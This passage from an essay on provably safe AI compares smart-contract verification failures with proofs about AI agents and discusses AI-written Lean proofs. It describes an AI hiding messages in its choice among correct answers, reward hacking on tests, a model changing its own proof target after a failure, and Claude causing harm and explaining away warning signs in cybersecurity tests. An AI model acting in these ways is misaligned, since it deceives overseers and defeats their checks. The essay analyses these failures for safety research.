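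In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro proposes instead that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, so that the proof only has to show that the machine can make no others. This design is sensible, and its rule is about as exact as a smart contract's. But it gives up the harder claim, that the sequences themselves can be proved safe, because the board decides what is safe without a proof. Omohundro says he never proposed having a machine decide which sequences are safe for people. Yet *Provably safe systems* describes AI that designs only molecules provably safe for humans, and an example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has an AI verify whether a sequence's risk is below a limit.

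Some of Dickson's criticism misdescribes the 2024 proposal. Martinez Suñe, who now works on ARIA's programme, points out that the proposal requires a measurable limit on risk, not a failure rate of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can plan well enough to be a serious danger, the world must be predictable enough for people to build a sufficiently accurate model of it. This does not follow. The AI needs only one harmful plan that works, and it can correct that plan along the way, whereas people need a model that they can check and that covers every plan the AI might try.

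Even a world made entirely of software may be too large to model. A commenter on Dickson's essay distinguishes between proving that a program resists attack and proving that it never harms another program. The first proof requires a description of only that program, while the second requires a description of every program it might affect, including any undiscovered bugs. Omohundro said in the same discussion that he was concentrating on making infrastructure safe against attacks by AI, which requires the first kind of proof, and ARIA chose a similar focus two years later.

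In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend that effort listing the threats and judging each one directly. He maintains a popular testing tool and says he likes formal verification, so his objection isn't a general dislike of the method. Dalrymple and colleagues' answer is that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world, and a formal model at least lets others see and challenge them. For KelpDAO, an explicit list of whom the system trusted might have exposed the single signer.

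In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that supporters talk about closed, well-understood settings when asked whether their plan is feasible, but about today's general AI when asked why it matters. He called the plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. His complaint is largely fair. Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do. Both exclusions cover a household agent that reads email and pays bills. Tether has since demonstrated part of the idea with a gatekeeper for programming agents, but it has no model of what happens outside the computer.

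Ammann's safeguard against hidden messages is similarly limited. An AI could pass on information through its choice among several correct answers, up to ten bits if there are 1,024 of them. If the verifier requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or refuse, which conveys one bit at most. That might work for some calculations, but no such proof is possible for a task like writing an email, which has many acceptable answers.

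### From contracts to agents

Critics of provably safe AI could cite smart contracts as further evidence. If experts could not make short programs safe before release, they may seem to have little hope of making AI agents safe. This inference depends on several assumptions, some much better supported than others.

The comparison depends on agents being harder to verify than contracts. This is clearly true of the model inside an agent, which is far larger than any contract and has no exact standard to meet. But a gatekeeper can be nearly as short and exact as a contract, so the comparison is much less discouraging for proofs about one. Tegmark and Omohundro would go further and replace the model with readable code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers who want a capable agent will still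 have to put an unproved model behind the gatekeeper.

Contracts also have the advantage that anyone can compare the bytecode at a contract's address with the bytecode in the proof. Dickson points out that a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether it is the system that was verified. Ammann proposes cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant hardware, which could help, but users would then also have to trust the hardware.

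Another assumption is that agents will face attackers as determined as those who rob contracts. An agent that reads strangers' messages and handles money probably will. An agent that schedules operating theatres for fifty known hospital employees has far fewer potential attackers, and the hospital can find out who sent each request. The history of contract failures may therefore make an agent in such a closed setting look riskier than it is. But somebody has to make sure that the setting is closed, which Anthropic and Irregular failed to do in their cybersecurity tests. Claude also caused harm in those tests without anyone attacking it.

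Many of the contract proofs were also too limited to be a fair test of formal verification, which weakens the inference. Certora had proved two properties of Balancer's pools, neither about prices, and MakerDAO's original proofs dealt with one function at a time. The engineers who verified the deposit contract were far more thorough, and there is no known theft from it. To that extent, the failures are evidence against how people used the method rather than against the method itself. But AI companies may use it no better, since they also have deadlines and commercial reasons to prove whatever is easiest. And because nobody has measured loss rates for verified contracts, defenders of the method cannot show that thorough proofs usually work.

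Finally, the inference does not account for the possibility that an agent may notice when something is wrong. Balancer's contract sold pool tokens for almost nothing because its formula gave that price. An agent in charge of the same pool might have questioned the collapsed price and stopped the sale. If agents could do this reliably, they would have a defence that no contract has. But nobody has proved that they can, and Claude Mythos 5 explained away repeated signs that its targets were real. The same ability also lets attackers try to persuade an agent that a theft is legitimate, which they cannot do with a contract.

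### What cheap proofs change

The effort needed to produce formal proofs has fallen very quickly. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had produced with Claude in 17 million lines of Lean. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that an independent checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

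Nobody had to read 17 million lines to be confident in the result, but people did have to make sure that the theorem was the right one. Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. 新智元's *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that Lean will accept a correct proof of a wrongly written statement. The table gives Buzzard's four questions and adds a fifth that matters for agents:

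| Question | Riemann hypothesis | Safety of an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | Experts had checked it before the proof existed | Somebody has to define which effects are acceptable |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | A computer can check this |
| Does it prove that statement and not a similar one? | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate copy of the statement | The same tools work once people agree on a statement |
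| Is the proof valid? | Several independent checkers accepted it | The same checkers work |
| Does the theorem describe the real world? | It doesn't need to, because it concerns only numbers | Somebody has to build a world model and test it |

No statement of "do no harm" is comparable to that of the Riemann hypothesis, which is short: all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had agreed on what the hypothesis meant for generations, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) provided a formal version more than a year before the proof.

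Cheap proofs would still help contract developers a great deal, because they could prove dozens of properties instead of two and repeat every proof after each change to the code. Even a failed attempt to prove a property can be useful, as MakerDAO found with its favourite equation. Ammann adds that AI tools for finding bugs help thieves as much as developers, whereas a proof that a type of bug is absent helps only developers.

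A proof checker may also be harder for an AI to fool than tests, as Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview. An AI rewarded for passing tests can write code that works only on those tests, but a proof has to cover every case. This protection fails if the AI can also change what it has to prove, as VeriGuard's model could after a failed proof.

Researchers disagree about how much AI will help with the specification and the world model. In a reply to Dickson, Omohundro cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with doctorates by 2026, and he thought this would lead to many safety applications. AI has since exceeded that forecast. Dickson had also expected AI to get better at proofs, but he doubted it would help soon enough with models and specifications, where there has been no comparable breakthrough. Ammann wants AI to suggest parts of a model and look for surprising cases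 that its human authors missed. She does not want to automate the work completely, because a mistaken or dishonest AI could build its errors into the model.

According to Ammann's 2026 thesis, as AI takes over the proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to examine carefully. Kleppmann and Baek had reached similar conclusions about AI-written proofs of software. ARIA is funding tools to help with this examination, for instance by showing people edge cases and hidden assumptions. The developers of an upgradeable contract can keep using such tools after release and correct what they find, but for an immutable contract or an agent with a fixed policy, people have to finish the examination before release, however quickly an AI can write the proof.
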